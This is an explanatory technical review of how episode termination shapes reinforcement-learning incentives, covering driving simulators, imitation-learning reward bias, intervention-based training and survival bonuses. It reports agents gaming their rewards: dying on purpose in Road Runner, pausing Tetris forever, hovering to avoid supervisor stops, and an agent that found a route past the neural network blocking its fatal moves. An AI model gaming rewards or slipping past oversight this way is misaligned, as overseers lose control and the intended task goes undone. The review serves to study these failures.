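Cornelisse and colleagues describe three options for a crashed car in GPUDrive, a simulator that replays scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic: it can drive on, stop where it is or disappear. If it drives on with a penalty, it may learn not to move, because an untrained car hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches its goal. More random exploration can prevent this. If the crashed car disappears, the designer doesn't need an explicit penalty, since the car can't reach its goal after a crash. But most early episodes then last fewer than ten steps, so the simulator spends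 much of its time on resets, and the cars may rarely reach some situations. Stopping the car is closest to what happens on a real road, but the other cars have to learn to drive around it.

Cornelisse and colleagues chose to let their cars keep driving after a collision. They report no scores for the other two options, so their comparison is practical advice rather than a measured result. It also seems to conflict with MetaDrive's documentation, which warns that ending episodes too often makes training too hard. The rewards probably explain the difference. A MetaDrive car is rewarded for every metre it drives, so it gets plenty of positive feedback even if it is penalised for a few crashes. The cars in GPUDrive get no reward until they reach their goals, but those goals are at most nine seconds away, so even an untrained car sometimes reaches them by chance.

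Other projects have made different choices. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops immediately and becomes an obstacle for the others. It continues to receive observations. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use both ending and continuing on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They give each car a random coefficient $C$ between 0 and 1, and a collision with another vehicle at $v$ metres per second costs

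$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

A collision ends the episode only if $C$ is at least 0.5. At 10 metres per second, a car with $C$ = 0.49 receives a penalty of 0.98 and keeps driving. A car with $C$ = 0.5 receives a penalty of 1 and also loses the reward for its remaining waypoints, worth 0.25 each. With all eight waypoints still ahead, its total loss could be as high as 3, but after the last waypoint, ending the episode adds almost nothing to the loss. Since the cars whose episodes end also receive the larger penalties, this experiment can't separate the effect of termination from that of penalty size.

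Sisask and colleagues end the episode at a collision because a real drive ends there too. This is reasonable for a serious crash, but less so for a scrape. When a collision ends the episode, the learned value leaves out everything that would have followed, as Honda and colleagues point out, even if the car could have driven on.

A collision may also be someone else's fault. CARLA counts a crash against the agent even when another car hits it from behind, and such crashes were among CaRL's most common failures. Ending a training episode on one penalises the agent for something it may have been unable to prevent. On nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues ignore collisions that happen while their car is stationary. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) penalises only the car at fault, and reports that this rule was important for stable training. It uses only a penalty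 for collisions, and reserves early termination for cars that end up facing away from their destination with no realistic chance of reaching it.

If every collision ends the episode, the car also never practises what to do afterwards. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a similar gap in a system that learned only from recordings of successful drives. After a crash, the system often kept accelerating and hit something else. In CARLA this sometimes improved its score, because the car could push its way out and finish the route. A real car should usually brake and stay where it is. To train that behaviour, a designer has to let some episodes continue after a crash and reward the car for stopping.

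## When do agents learn to fail on purpose?

When a crash ends a simulated drive, the car loses any reward it could still have earned. But if driving on would only bring negative reward, crashing raises the car's return, and the car will learn to crash, a behaviour called termination-seeking.

Suppose an agent can either fail on the next step or carry on, and the step itself earns the same reward both ways. Failing then adds the termination reward $r_e$, which is zero if the designer hasn't set one. Carrying on adds $\gamma V$, where $V$ is the value of the best continuation the agent has found so far. The agent learns to fail if

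$$r_e > \gamma V$$

Early in training, an agent has usually found only poor ways to continue, so $V$ can be far below $V^*$, the value under the best possible policy. If $r_e$ is above $\gamma V^*$, failing is optimal under the rewards as written. If $r_e$ lies between $\gamma V$ and $\gamma V^*$, failing is only a local optimum, and the agent would stop failing on purpose if it learned to earn more by continuing.

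### A pit beside the start

A robot starts next to a pit, with a goal 20 steps away. Every step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the pit ends the episode and adds a termination reward of −5. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and there is no discounting.

| Behaviour | Return if the goal pays 10 | Return if the goal pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | −10 | 30 |
| Step into the pit | −6 | −6 |
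| Wander until time runs out | −200 | −200 |

If the reward for reaching the goal is 10, the best policy is to step into the pit. The designer meant the −5 as a penalty, but the total reward for walking to the goal is even lower, including the 10. More training can't correct this, because the robot has already learned the best policy for these rewards.

If the goal pays 50, the best policy is to walk to it, but an untrained robot rarely gets there. It scores about −200 by wandering, so the pit is a large improvement. Suppose that after some practice the robot reaches the goal in 20 steps with probability $q$ and otherwise wanders until time runs out. Heading for the goal beats the pit only if

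$$30q - 200(1-q) > -6$$

which requires $q$ to be above 0.84. The robot is unlikely to get that much practice, because once it steps into the pit every time, each episode supplies a single step of data.

The two problems need penalties of different sizes. With a goal reward of 10, any $r_e$ below −9 makes walking to the goal the best policy. But a robot that can only wander early in training still earns more by entering the pit until $r_e$ falls below −199. A designer who isn't sure which problem has occurred can restart training from a policy that already reaches the goal. If the robot learns to return to the pit, the rewards are causing the problem.

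Discounting can turn a local optimum into a global one. Suppose the goal is moved 200 steps away and its reward is 500. Without discounting, walking to the goal has a return of 300. At γ = 0.99 the return is about −19, which is worse than the pit, because the goal reward shrinks to 68 while the early step penalties are barely discounted. At γ = 0.999 the return is about 228.

### The reward range of an ideal agent

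*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves when failing is optimal for an idealised agent that knows its environment completely and maximises expected reward. After each action, the environment returns a percept (an observation and a reward). Martin and colleagues allow the probabilities of all possible percepts to add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability of death, after which the agent receives nothing and does nothing.

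Suppose an action leads to a reward of 0.6 with probability 0.9 and to no percept, meaning death, with probability 0.1. The expected reward on that step is 0.54, the same as if death were a state that gave zero reward forever. Martin and colleagues prove that modelling death as missing probability or as a zero-reward state always gives the same values. The agent therefore treats death as worth zero, even though no one assigned it that value.

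If rewards are never negative, the agent therefore avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action is worth more than zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 changes death from the worst outcome to the best. Adding an explicit death state, with a reward that the designer chooses, removes this dependence on the reward range. These results apply only to certain death, so the agent may still take risks like the walker's fast gait.

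Martin and colleagues also study AIXI, a theoretical agent that must learn about its environment and that no computer can run exactly. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. It can never observe its own death, so no evidence makes it less confident, and its estimate of the risk along the path it follows shrinks to zero regardless of the true risk. It may still expect to die from something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

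Ordinary episodic training doesn't have this limitation, because the learning algorithm keeps the data from failed episodes and uses them in later ones. An agent can therefore learn to avoid a pit, or learn that falling into it yields a higher return than avoiding it.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose death-seeking as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it threatened people. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent poses risks of its own and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. Such an agent also does useful work only while it can't end itself, so the designer would have to keep the means out of reach of a useful agent but within reach of a dangerous one.

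### Rewards learned from an expert

Designers can check the sign of a reward they write by hand, but in imitation learning a neural network often produces the reward, and its sign can depend on which formula the programmer chose.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent on recordings of an expert. A network called the discriminator looks at each state and action and outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. The agent earns more when its steps resemble the expert's. Three formulas for turning $D$ into a reward are common:

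| Reward | $D$ = 0.1 | $D$ = 0.5 | $D$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that when an ended episode counts as zero, the signs of these rewards can encourage agents to prolong episodes or end them early. The first formula is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus even for steps that look nothing like the expert's. The second is never positive, so it penalises every step. The third, from a related method called AIRL, can have either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. This is the local optimum from the pit example, since an agent that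 imitated well would earn more.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the opposite bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator gives $D$ = 0.5 for the step from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Under the first formula, with natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the returns are

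$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44$$

The detour yields a higher return because the agent collects the first reward twice. The direct route would yield more only if the reward for the first step were below about 2 per cent of the reward for the last one, and here it is 63 per cent.

This bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step and no information about the expert. On a one-legged hopper task, where episodes end when the hopper falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score.

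### Giving the ending a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for what comes after an ending, where other methods assume zero. Their procedure has five steps:

1. When an episode by the expert or the agent reaches a terminal state, the program redirects its last transition to an absorbing state. Episodes that run out of time stay as they are.
2. The program adds one more transition, from the absorbing state back to itself.
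3. An extra input marks the absorbing state with a 1, and all its other inputs are zero.
4. The discriminator trains on these transitions along with the rest, which gives the absorbing state a learned reward $r_a$.
5. The agent's learning algorithm uses $r_a$ in its targets, so the last real step, with reward $r_T$, has the return

$$r_T + \gamma r_a + \gamma^2 r_a + \dots = r_T + \frac{\gamma r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

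Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting the right-hand side directly was much less stable than letting the algorithm learn the value through repeated updates.

If an expert hopper never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data, and the discriminator assigns it a low $D$. If $D$ is 0.1, the third formula gives $r_a$ = −2.2, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted return after a fall is about −218. If the expert's episodes instead end because it completes the task, while the agent's episodes time out, $D$ is high in the absorbing state and the agent has an incentive to end the episode.

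The researchers tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied the demonstrations. With the first formula and no correction, the arm failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. With the full method, it learned quickly. The researchers report that AIRL's formula also needs the correction to keep agents from ending episodes early.

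The third step creates a weakness. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so a robot that falls into a pit receives the same reward from then on as one that reaches the goal. The discriminator can distinguish the two outcomes only by the steps before the ending.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) avoids the bias in another way. Its agents follow written instructions in a grid world, and the discriminator judges a whole episode at once. The agent receives its learned reward only on the last step, so it can't collect more by prolonging the episode. The drawback is that a single reward at the end gives the agent little information about which earlier actions were good.

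### Opposite biases in the same algorithm

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of tasks designed to detect this bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states for ten moves, or end the episode early by moving from the second state to a third. It can do this on its second move at the earliest. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep alternating, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave. An agent that acts at random lasts just under four moves on average.

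Freire and colleagues ran three public implementations of GAIL on both tasks, with demonstrations from an optimal expert and 15 training runs each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, so they were prolonging episodes regardless of what the expert did. The third had the reverse pattern. All three implement the same published algorithm, and a researcher who tested only one of them on a walking task could credit imitation for a good result that came from a reward whose sign happened to suit the task.

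A method that learns rewards from comparisons failed differently. It compared segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks, so it could not learn whether to stay in the episode. The learned reward kept its random starting value, and some runs matched the expert while others did no better than random.

One of the two implementations that always stayed came from `imitation`, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms. Its documentation now warns against testing them on episodes of variable length. In CartPole, a standard task, the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative, because the rule for ending episodes provides the other information it needs.

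According to the documentation, the absorbing-state correction lets every algorithm exploit this information leak equally well but doesn't remove it. By default, the library stops with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or the comparison method on variable-length episodes. Users can override the check, for example when the ending rule is trivial and the task is hard, as with a robot that must not fall over while it solves a Rubik's cube.

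### Dying to replay level 1

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die on purpose near the end of the first level. If the bird dies at the right moment, it repeats part of level 1. The agent scores more there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The paper calls this a local optimum that no human player would get stuck in.

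Dying helps the agent here because it sends the agent back to a place where it already knows how to score. If training had ended the episode at each death and counted no later reward, this gain would have disappeared.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent every death on level 1. A person watched the agent for the first four and a half hours and blocked fatal moves. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way past the network. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The position looked unlike the network's training examples, which is probably why the network didn't block the move. After the researchers corrected mislabelled examples and retrained the network, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without oversight.

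The researchers also trained an agent without blocking and gave it a penalty for dying that exceeded the best return of an unrestricted agent by 15,000. Dying on purpose could no longer increase the agent's return, yet the death rate didn't seem to be falling to zero. At random times, the agent got stuck with a policy that made it die quickly. In Pong, where a similar problem occurred, the cause seemed to be forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making the forbidden move sometimes rose as high as 0.3, and failures became much rarer when the researchers switched learning off. So an agent that keeps failing hasn't necessarily learned that failing increases its return.

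### A fear signal that shortened episodes

A more recent case is *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), which set out to make agents avoid danger. The agents trained in a simulated street scene called Sidewalk, where an episode lasts up to 150 steps and entering the dangerous area ends it without any penalty. Reaching the goal earns less than 1, and the reward falls with every step.

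Sanchez and colleagues gave one of their agents an extra "fear" reward based on how closely its current view resembled stored pictures of the danger. This reward was always at least slightly negative, even in safe places. Episodes with it lasted 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for the same algorithm without it. Neither agent earned appreciable reward from the goal, so reaching the goal early doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that the fear reward penalized the agent for each step it survived, which made it optimal to end the episode.

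The size of the signal supports this explanation. It added up to about −30 per episode, or roughly −0.5 per step, so even the full goal reward would have offset only about two steps of it. Failing was therefore optimal under the combined reward unless the goal was about as close as the danger.

The new method in the same paper gives no fear signal until the similarity between the agent's last few steps and recorded approaches to the danger passes a threshold. With low and medium thresholds, episodes lasted 129 and 135 steps respectively. With a high threshold they lasted 108, slightly fewer than with no fear signal. The new signal also uses sequences of images instead of single images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant penalty. Each version had only five runs, and none of these agents found the goal reliably.

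### Remedies and their side effects

| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to fail | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus | Carrying on is worth more | If the bonus is too large, the agent lingers |
| Non-negative rewards | No step earns less than an ended episode | Less reason to finish quickly |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | The value of ending is no longer fixed at zero | The ending rule still gives information away |
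| Fixed-length episodes | Failing no longer stops the costs | More data from hopeless states |
| Termination reward | Failing is worth less | If the penalty is too large, the agent avoids the task |

The range of survival bonuses that work can be very narrow. Suppose the pit example has a goal reward of 10 and a bonus $b$ for every step except one into the pit. For a robot that can already find the goal, walking there earns more than stepping into the pit once $b$ is above 0.2. A beginner that can only wander needs $b$ above 0.97 to stay out of the pit. But if $b$ is above about 1.06, wandering for 200 steps earns more than reaching the goal, because reaching it stops the bonus. A goal reward of 50 raises that upper limit to about 1.28. A designer who can't calculate these limits in advance may stop the robot from choosing the pit but make it avoid the goal, or the reverse.

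Non-negative rewards avoid most of that tuning. If the reward is 0 for every step, 0 for the pit and 10 for the goal, any chance of reaching the goal is better than falling into the pit. Only discounting then gives the robot a reason to hurry. At γ = 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 8.3 after 20 steps and 3.7 after 100. If the step rewards are positive, perhaps for being near the goal, the robot may earn a higher return by staying near it and never arriving. Agents trained with GAIL's first formula have the same problem.

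With fixed-length episodes, the simulation continues after the robot falls into the pit, and the robot receives a reward of −1 per step until time runs out. Falling in immediately then gives a return of −205, slightly worse than wandering. The designer also has to decide what happens after success. If the −1 per step continued there too, every successful episode would have a return of −190, however quickly the robot arrived. The *imitation* documentation recommends fixed lengths for testing imitation algorithms, but notes that variable lengths tend to speed up ordinary reinforcement learning.

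Some tasks need data from after the failure. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a humanoid to fall safely and get up, so collisions don't end the episode. The episode ends early only if a joint or the body exceeds a speed limit. The reward includes penalties for hitting the ground hard, and under ordinary early termination the robot could cut those penalties short by falling. Here it has to recover, although it could still end the episode by exceeding a speed limit. A designer who doesn't need data from after the failure can instead code the ending as a truncation, as *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* does for human stops.

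The most direct remedy is the termination reward, which designers often make large. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to manoeuvre out of tight spaces with rewards of 500 for reaching the exit, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. With such large penalties, a robot early in training could score best by not moving. The designers therefore add small rewards for speed and turning, which discourage freezing, and for motion towards the exit. A robot can also collect the speed and turning rewards by shuttling back and forth, so they have to stay small compared with the reward for getting out.

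*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a similar addition. Its legged robot earned reward for following speed commands and lost reward for behaviour that led to termination. The robot remained timid and never made the crossing until the designers added a bonus for keeping its forward speed close to the command. The penalties may have made it timid.

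## What do agents do to avoid being stopped?

A robot can avoid falling during a crossing by not attempting it. An ending rule marks some behaviour as unacceptable but doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. Many policies may never trigger the rule, including some that never do the task.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gives an example from Lunar Lander, a Gymnasium task in which a small craft must land on a pad. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The craft received no reward for landing, only a penalty for each stop, and it learned to stay away from the ground.

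The training method was reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF), which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) designed for robots that have a person watching them but no written reward function. The person takes control when the robot does something wrong. The step just before a takeover receives a reward of −1, and every other step receives 0. The person needs to recognise mistakes but doesn't have to be good at the task. In simulated tests, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best methods that imitate the person's corrections.

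Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to step in after a bad action. The lander's supervisor fits that assumption because it stops fast descents near the ground, which are bad actions. But a lander that hovers until time runs out has a return of 0. One that tries to land can't do better than 0, and does worse on average if there is any chance of being stopped. Hovering is therefore optimal, and a lander that can't yet descend gently gets a better return by hovering than by trying to land.

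A reward for landing would break the tie. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) studied emergency stops for agents that also receive a task reward. The stops ended attempts from which the agent had little left to learn, so it needed much less training data but performed slightly worse.

### The policies that never trigger a stop

Suppose the lander faces the same choice at every step: hover, descend slowly or descend fast. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible policies form a triangle with one pure choice at each corner. If the supervisor stops only fast descents, the stop rate is zero along the whole edge between hovering and descending slowly. If the supervisor also stops hovering, the stop rate is zero only at the corner for slow descent.

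*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* extends this picture to any task with a finite number of states and actions. It describes a policy π by the share of its time that it spends on each action $a$ in each state $s$, with earlier steps counting for more:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

If policies may choose actions at random, the achievable sets of shares form a polytope, a solid with flat sides in many dimensions. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor stops the agent for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The stop rate is

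$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The stop rate is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies with the lowest stop rate always form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a large flat side. An action that doesn't immediately cause a stop can still put a policy outside this face, because it may lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable.

The paper calls a stop rule informative if all the policies on the face do about equally well at the real task. Suppose that in the triangle, only slow descent earns reward, at 1 per step. If the supervisor stops only fast descents, policies on the edge earn from 0 to 1 per step. If the supervisor also stops hovering, the one remaining policy earns 1 per step, so avoiding stops is the same as doing the task.

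On a large face, the outcome depends on how the learning algorithm breaks ties. RLIF uses an algorithm with an entropy bonus, which favours varied actions. On the triangle's edge, a very small bonus would make the lander hover half the time and descend slowly the other half. In the real task, the bonus probably pushes the lander upwards, because nearly any action is safe high above the ground and few are safe close to it. *Viability of Future Actions* found a similar preference for keeping away from a cliff. RLIF's landers also behaved quite differently between training runs.

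### Keeping the policy close to an earlier one

The remedy in the same paper, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), breaks ties in favour of a policy that already knows something about the task. This prior policy, $\pi_0$, might come from imitating demonstrations. RIFT maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

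The first term penalises stops. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the prior's and is zero when they match. The weight ω (omega) is small, 0.001 for the lander, so training puts avoiding stops first and uses closeness to the prior to choose among the policies that remain.

Suppose the prior in the triangle hovers 20 per cent of the time, descends slowly 50 per cent and descends fast 30 per cent. With a tiny ω, RIFT removes the fast descents and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving 29 per cent hovering and 71 per cent slow descent. This is better than RLIF's even split, but only because the prior already descended slowly more often than it hovered.

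The researchers prove that the best policy under this objective has a stop rate no higher than the prior's, but this doesn't guarantee success at the task. They also show that no tie-breaking rule suits every task, because if the face contains more than one point, some reward function makes the chosen point the wrong one. To test this, they built a prior by training a policy only to avoid stops. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly changed the success rate.

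Task success collapsed in the earlier experiment where stops carried no penalty but still counted as terminations. That experiment used the same objective, with only the pull towards the prior left, so training should have kept the lander's policy as it was.

The researchers explain that a stopped lander can't collect the other terms of its objective. This would deter it from getting stopped only if those terms added up to a positive value. In the exact objective they wouldn't, because a policy identical to the prior scores zero at every step, the same as after a stop. But the working version used an entropy bonus, whose weight adjusted automatically during training, and an approximation of the prior's probabilities. Either could make an ordinary step worth more than zero. A designer who adds such terms for stability may therefore also penalize being stopped. The researchers avoid this problem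 by counting every stop as a truncation.

### Late, mistaken and missing stops

RIFT's lander learned to land when stops were based on its rate of descent. When the researchers made the stop zone overlap with the descents of the expert policy they had used as a model, the lander came down more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. Stop rules based on horizontal measurements worked less well, and some landers crashed because those rules didn't cover hitting the ground too hard.

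In further tests, a simulated expert stopped the agent whenever its action was worse than the expert's own by more than a set amount. The researchers also delayed each stop to imitate slow human reactions. RLIF in this comparison is the same algorithm with ω set to zero, so the difference comes from the prior's place in the objective. The table shows success rates:

| Delay before the stop | RLIF | RIFT |
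|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 16 steps | 39% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results for delays of up to 20 steps have margins of error of 16 to 27 percentage points, so the variation among them means little. At a delay of 32 steps, RLIF clearly failed. A late stop penalizes an action that had nothing to do with the mistake, which leaves RLIF without a useful signal, but RIFT can still rely on the prior.

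RIFT also worked well when stops were missing. When the expert failed to react on 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop, RIFT succeeded 95 per cent of the time and RLIF 20 per cent. Stops at random moments reduced success more, because they also prevented the agent from seeing the rest of the episode. When even good attempts had a 95 per cent chance of a mistaken stop, RIFT succeeded 85 per cent of the time and RLIF 38 per cent. When that chance rose to 99 per cent, both succeeded about 60 per cent of the time.

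An agent trained with RLIF can also do the task poorly instead of avoiding it. On the simulated cheetah, the RLIF agent learned to bounce up and down while moving forward slowly, whereas the RIFT agent learned to run faster. The gap between the methods narrowed when the expert stopped the agent for smaller mistakes, as expected from the geometry.

These supervisors were all programs, but *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks, in 24 training runs. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot had stopped making progress, or had lost ground, over the preceding steps. Its latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times.

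A supervisor like this would eventually stop a hovering lander, which rules out some of the idle policies. But such a supervisor also weakens the assumption behind RLIF, because the last action before a takeover may be no worse than the twenty before it. In a separate test with four people and two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the available training time. A method that had the real task reward also failed, so the short training time may be as responsible as the penalty for takeovers.

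### An observer who keeps count

People may also put up with one mistake and lose patience after several. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model an observer who adds up a cost that the agent never sees. At step $h$, the observer ends the episode with probability

$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(b-\sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t\big)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of the agent's action at step $t$, and $b$ sets how tolerant the observer is. Suppose $b$ is 5 and each mistake has a cost of 1. The chance of a stop at each step is 0.7 per cent with no mistakes, 12 per cent after three and 50 per cent after five. At 12 per cent, the agent has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting another ten steps. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

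The agent keeps its ordinary reward, which is never negative, and earns nothing after a stop. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that this makes avoiding stops and collecting reward the same goal, because an agent that lasts longer can earn more. However, an agent that did nothing would last a long time but earn little.

The costs are hard to learn because the agent can infer them only from when it is stopped. A step without a stop is also evidence, because it makes a high accumulated cost less likely. The method therefore looks for the costs that best explain every recorded step, including those where the episode continued. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated cost of an action shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in the same state and at the same step of an episode.

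Their first algorithm, TermCRL, then plans as if untried actions had lower costs and higher rewards than the data suggest, so the agent keeps testing them. Its total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound is loose. With everything else equal, doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by about 19. It also becomes very weak if the observer almost always or almost never stops the agent, because the stops then provide little information about the costs.

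For larger problems they use neural networks in a method called TermPG. Three networks each estimate the cost of every recent action, and TermPG takes the lowest estimate each time. It adds these up over a fixed window, on the assumption that the observer forgets older mistakes, and gives the total to the policy as an extra input. The estimated chance of a stop then reduces the value of the future:

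$$Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + \big(1-\rho(C)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a',C')\big]$$

$C$ is the accumulated cost and $C'$ is its value at the next step. For simplicity, $\rho$ includes the tolerance $b$ here. The factor $1-\rho(C)$ plays the same role as $1-\delta$ in CaT, except that CaT's designer specifies the limits and TermPG has to infer them.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game in which the car earns reward for overtaking. In one version, an observer disliked the car collecting coins. In the other, the observer was a model trained on 512 stops by five people, who had watched recorded drives and ended them when they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers also used small versions of Atari games with added dislikes, such as leaving the paddle at the side of the screen in Breakout. The scores are total rewards, averaged over five runs:

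| Method | Driving, coins | Driving, human model | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 5.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary learning with memory | 3.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| TermPG with a constant discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The paper's text describes the score with coins as double the best competing score, but 8.7 is 47 per cent more than 5.9. With the human model, the difference between 8.3 and 7.4 is smaller than the variation between runs. A version of TermPG that also subtracted the estimated cost from the reward reached 11.8 with the human model, but scored lower than plain TermPG with coins and in Breakout.

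Much of the improvement depends on the variable discount, since scores drop in all three columns without it. Memory alone didn't help, although an agent with memory could in principle work out how much cost it had built up. TermPG was less sensitive to how long the observer remembers mistakes, and most of its scores changed little when the researchers gave it a window half or twice the true length.

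### Games in which surviving is enough

In some tasks, an agent can do well mostly by keeping the episode from ending. In Breakout, the player loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle, so the player has to keep hitting the ball to survive, which also breaks the bricks that earn points. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in this game. The end-of-episode signal therefore leaks information about the task.

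Burda and colleagues wanted to know how much an agent could learn from curiosity alone. Across 54 games and simulations, they rewarded agents for failing to predict the consequences of their own actions. With the error measure they used, this reward is never negative, so ending episodes at death would have taught the agents to survive, and the researchers might have credited curiosity for the result. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal and let value estimates continue past each death.

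The agents still tended to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict easily, so dying brought little reward. In Road Runner, a similar reset encouraged the agent to die because it returned the agent to a place where it knew how to score.

An agent that can pause a game can avoid losing without playing well. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program to play Nintendo Entertainment System games. It identified numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise as a player makes progress, then searched for button presses that would raise them. Cracked's *Tetris*, an article about the program, says it dropped blocks without trying to place them well or clear rows. Just before the stack reached the top of the screen, it paused the game and left it paused.

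Murphy's program chose its moves by trying out possible futures and didn't learn from finished episodes, but its situation was much like the lander's. It had found no way to play well and could avoid losing only by pausing forever. Disabling the pause button would have removed that escape without making the program better at clearing rows.

### When standing still pays

A survival bonus can have the same effect as a pause button. Suppose a walker that stands still never falls and earns only the bonus $b$ per step. Walking earns an extra $v$ per step but carries a probability $p$ of a fall, which ends the episode and adds the termination reward $r_e$. Standing still is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$, so a fall loses $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$ in future bonuses as well as whatever $r_e$ takes away. Standing still has the higher return if the average loss per step from falling exceeds the extra reward for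 walking:

$$p\left(\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma} - r_e\right) > v$$

With $v = 1$, $b = 1$, γ = 0.99 and no termination reward, walking earns a higher return than standing still only if the walker falls less than once in 99 time steps. Raising the bonus to 5 lowers this threshold to once in 495, as would keeping the bonus at 1 and adding a termination reward of −396. An untrained walker falls far more often than once in 99 time steps, which helps explain why the walkers that Reda and colleagues trained with a bonus of 5 balanced without taking a step. Sun and colleagues saw milder caution when they lowered $r_e$.

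A walker that never fell would earn more by walking than by standing still, however large the bonus for staying upright. So if practice can eliminate falls, standing still is only a local optimum. But standing still becomes the best policy when some falls are unavoidable and the bonus is large enough.

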